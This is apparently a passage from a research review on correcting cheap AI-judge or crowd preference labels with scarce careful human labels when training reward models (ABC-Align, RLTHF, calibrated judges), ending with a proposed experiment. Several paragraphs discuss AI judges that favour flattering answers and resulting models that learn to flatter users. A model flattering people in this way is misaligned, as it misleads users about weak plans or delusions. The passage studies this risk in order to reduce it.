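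Models rather than people judged the finished images. Gemini chose the corrected XL model over the one trained on all the human labels in about 57% of comparisons and the other in about 30%, but PickScore rated the two models equally. At least one of these measures must predict people's preferences poorly.

Pham and colleagues also kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the number of AI labels from 3,000 to 98,000. The corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. The uncorrected mixture's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. The correction prevented the extra AI labels from doing harm, but they brought little benefit.

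### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction cannot get below the floor set by the number of reference labels. Frankel and colleagues therefore designed ABC-Align to accept some bias in exchange for less noise. At each training step, it combines three gradients:

$$\hat g = a\,g^{\text{ref}}_n + b\,g^{\text{cheap}}_N + (1-a-b)\,g^{\text{cheap}}_n$$

The first comes from the reference labels on the calibration subset, the second from the cheap labels on the large set, and the third from the cheap labels on the subset. If *a* is 1, this is the usual unbiased correction, with *b* serving as λ. If *a* is less than 1, a share 1 − *a* of the cheap labels' bias remains. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the model learns only from the cheap labels on the large set.

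If cheap labels are unlimited, the best value of *a* is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where *B* is the size of the cheap labels' bias and *S*/*n* is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can reach with *n* reference labels. The method should lean on the cheap labels, with *a* below one half, when their bias is smaller than the standard error of the best unbiased estimate.

The table applies this to the earlier estimate of how often people prefer a flattering answer, where the AI judge's figure was 12 points too high. It also shows a judge whose figure is only 2 points off but that tracks individual judgements equally well.

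| Judge's bias | Reference labels | Best *a* | Typical error, unbiased | Typical error, some bias allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 400 | 0.97 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 points | 400 | 0.47 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 12 points | 20 | 0.62 | 9.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 2 points | 20 | 0.04 | 9.4 points | 2.0 points |

The method helps when the judge is nearly unbiased or careful judgements are very scarce, but it does not help with 400 reference labels and a badly biased judge.

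A developer doesn't know *B* in advance and has to estimate it during training. The reinforcement learning version of ABC-Align splits the items with reference labels in half, measures the gap between the gradients from the reference labels and those from the cheap labels in each half, and multiplies the two gaps. Chance errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, leaving the squared bias.

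The formula minimises total error, which may not be what a developer cares about most. If an AI judge is accurate on nearly everything but approves of flattery when users describe their delusions, its overall bias is small. ABC-Align could then give the judge's labels a large weight and leave that dangerous error mostly in place.

In the main tests, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on the Skywork collection, with reference labels for 1–10% of the pairs and random flips in the rest. ABC-Align was the most accurate method at every setting. In the hardest case, with 1% reference labels and 20% flips, it predicted 77% of held-out labels, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the reference labels alone. The researchers also tried cheap labels from other reward models, with about 4,000 reference labels:

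| Source of cheap labels | Its agreement with the reference | Reference labels only | Uncorrected mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align does best in every row, but two results are odd. The Llama source agreed with the held-out labels more often than any model trained with its help, so a developer could have used that source as the reward model instead. Training adjusted only the model's final scoring layer, which may explain its lower accuracy. ABC-Align also gained five points with a source no better than chance, although in theory the best it can do with such labels is ignore them. As with CLIP, something other than the information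 in those labels may have helped, such as steadier training.

The advantage carried over to training language models. With direct preference optimisation and 5% reference labels, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy on held-out pairs, three points more than the unbiased correction. Training on reference labels alone reached 68%, even with six times as many of them. That test used the UltraFeedback dataset, whose original scores came from GPT-4, so the labels treated as human came from another AI judge. In a test on school mathematics, where the reference was an automatic check of the answer, ABC-Align led by 1.5 to 2 points.

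### Choosing what people check

All these methods assume that the developer picks the items for reference labels at random. Another approach is to send people only the items that the AI judge has probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report that this matched full human annotation with 6–7% as many human labels.

In their method, GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. They keep the labels with strong agreement and reverse those with the strongest disagreement without human review. People check the doubtful pairs ranked next to the reversed ones. A new reward model learns from the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label counted several times, and the cycle repeats.

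On Anthropic's dataset, the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after humans labeled 6% of the data. The researchers used the final reward model to relabel all the data, then trained a language model on the new labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose this model's answers over the starting model's in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure was 55.7% for training on all the human labels, 52.5% for adding human labels to a random 6% of the data, and 49.2% for using GPT-4o's labels alone.

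"Full human annotation" here means the dataset's existing labels, which came from crowd workers making quick choices. The researchers revealed these labels for the selected pairs and did not collect careful judgements. They suggest the method may have beaten the full set by filtering out some of the workers' errors.

The comparison with random selection is also less informative than it looks, because the labels for randomly chosen pairs were neither filtered nor given extra weight. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeted selection but removed both steps, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% in five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the complete method. Targeted selection was therefore not enough on its own, and nobody knows how well randomly chosen pairs would have done with the same filtering and weighting.

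For values, the greater danger is an AI judge that is consistently wrong. If GPT-4o always labels the more flattering response as better, the reward model learns the same preference and gives those labels high confidence, so the method never sends them to a person. The method also checks some confidently labelled pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal a judge that gets the whole task wrong, but it would probably miss a bias that affects one pair in twenty.

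Suppose an AI judge mislabels half of 1,000 doubtful pairs and 5% of 9,000 pairs that look safe. If people review 400 doubtful pairs, they will correct about 200 labels, compared with about 38 if they review 400 pairs chosen at random. But the 450 errors among the safe-looking pairs would all remain, and if they all favour flattering answers, a model trained on these labels will still learn to flatter. The most precise estimate of the judge's overall error rate would come from using only about 80 of the 400 reviews on doubtful pairs. A sensible compromise is to review doubtful pairs at a higher rate while giving every pair a known chance of review.

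Developers must also decide how many people should judge each item. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict what share of people prefer a reply, using either ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts or one label on each of 50,000. A single label per prompt can be enough. If 70% of people prefer the reply, and training penalises the squared difference between the prediction *p* and each label, the average penalty is

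$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$$

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. With Google's Gemma as the judge, the mean squared error was 0.076 for single labels and 0.097 for ten per prompt. The two versions also used different training methods, and Gemini supplied all the labels while playing various characters, so this is only weak evidence for spreading human judgements widely.

Recommender platforms could also use a few careful answers to rank a much larger collection. A video site could ask some viewers the next day whether a video had been worth their time, train a model to predict their answers from clicks and viewing time, and rank every video by its predicted answer. This would reduce the measurement error in clicks, but viewers would still choose whether to answer, so the sample would still be self-selected.

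### Who supplied the reference labels

| Test | Cheap labels | Reference labels | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epping and colleagues | App users | Specialists' answers | Specialists' answers |
| Xia and colleagues | Random flips or an AI model | Existing human labels or another AI model | AI models |
| Pham and colleagues | An AI model | Existing human labels | Automatic scores and an AI model |
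| Frankel and colleagues | Random flips or reward models | Existing dataset labels or checked answers | Held-out labels or checked answers |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Existing human labels | Held-out labels and an AI model |

None of these tests used in-depth feedback as the reference or had people judge the behaviour of a finished language model. Most show that a method can recover the labels in an existing dataset. If the crowd workers who labelled that dataset chose hastily, a method that recovered their labels perfectly would reproduce their hasty choices. A reward model can also predict most held-out labels correctly while systematically favouring one kind of answer in the rest, so high accuracy does not rule out a shift in values.

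Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, offer a more demanding measure. They group judgements by the reasons people gave, by a list of recognised values, or by background, and train a model to make its predictions match the actual shares within each group. Suppose 80% of people who care most about honesty prefer a frank reply, but only 20% of an equally large group who care most about kindness do. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is right on average but wrong by 30 percentage points for each group.

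### The missing experiment

Researchers could test a hybrid design directly by correcting ordinary users' quick choices with in-depth judgements and then asking people about the resulting model. They could start with 20,000 pairs of replies to prompts drawn at random from a chatbot's log, with users' permission. Users who accept an invitation in the chat would make one quick choice per pair. These labels would contain both selection error and measurement error.

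The researchers would then draw 2,000 of these pairs at random and recruit 400 people drawn at random from the list of users, with good pay and repeated reminders. Each person would judge five pairs both quickly and in a session of about six minutes per pair, a week apart and in random order. The sessions would take 200 hours in total. The researchers would train models on five sets of labels:

| Arm | Training labels |
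|---|---|
| More clicks | The 20,000 cheap labels and 12,000 more, which take about another 200 hours |
| Sessions only | The 2,000 session judgements |
| Mixture | The 20,000 cheap labels and 2,000 session judgements, uncorrected |
| Quick correction | The 20,000 cheap labels, corrected with the recruits' quick choices |
| Session correction | The 20,000 cheap labels, corrected with the same recruits' session judgements |

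The last two arms use the same people and pairs, so a difference between them would show the effect of careful judgement. A difference between the first and fourth arms would mainly show the effect of recruiting people at random. Each arm needs several training runs from at least two base models, because 2,000 session judgements might leave much of what a reward model learned in pretraining unchanged.

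To measure the main outcome, a new random sample of users would try the session-corrected model and one of the other four on their own questions, without knowing which was which. A month later, they would say which one they would rather keep. This question resembles neither a quick click nor a session, so it should not favour any arm's format. To detect a 55 to 45 split with 80% probability, after allowing for four comparisons, the researchers would need about 1,100 answers per comparison. They would have to recruit about 1,600 people for each in case 30% drop out.

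The researchers should also measure how often each model flatters people on a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for an opinion on a weak business plan, and whether its reward model predicts preferences accurately within groups that gave different reasons. If only 200 of the 2,000 pairs contrast flattery with frankness, the estimated share preferring flattery would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a shift of 10 points or more. For rarer problems, they would have to sample the relevant pairs at higher, known rates.

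If users preferred the session-corrected model to the one corrected with quick choices, the sessions would have improved the model outside the laboratory too. If they had no clear preference between those two but preferred both to the model trained on more clicks, a developer should spend the money on recruiting representative users rather than on longer sessions.
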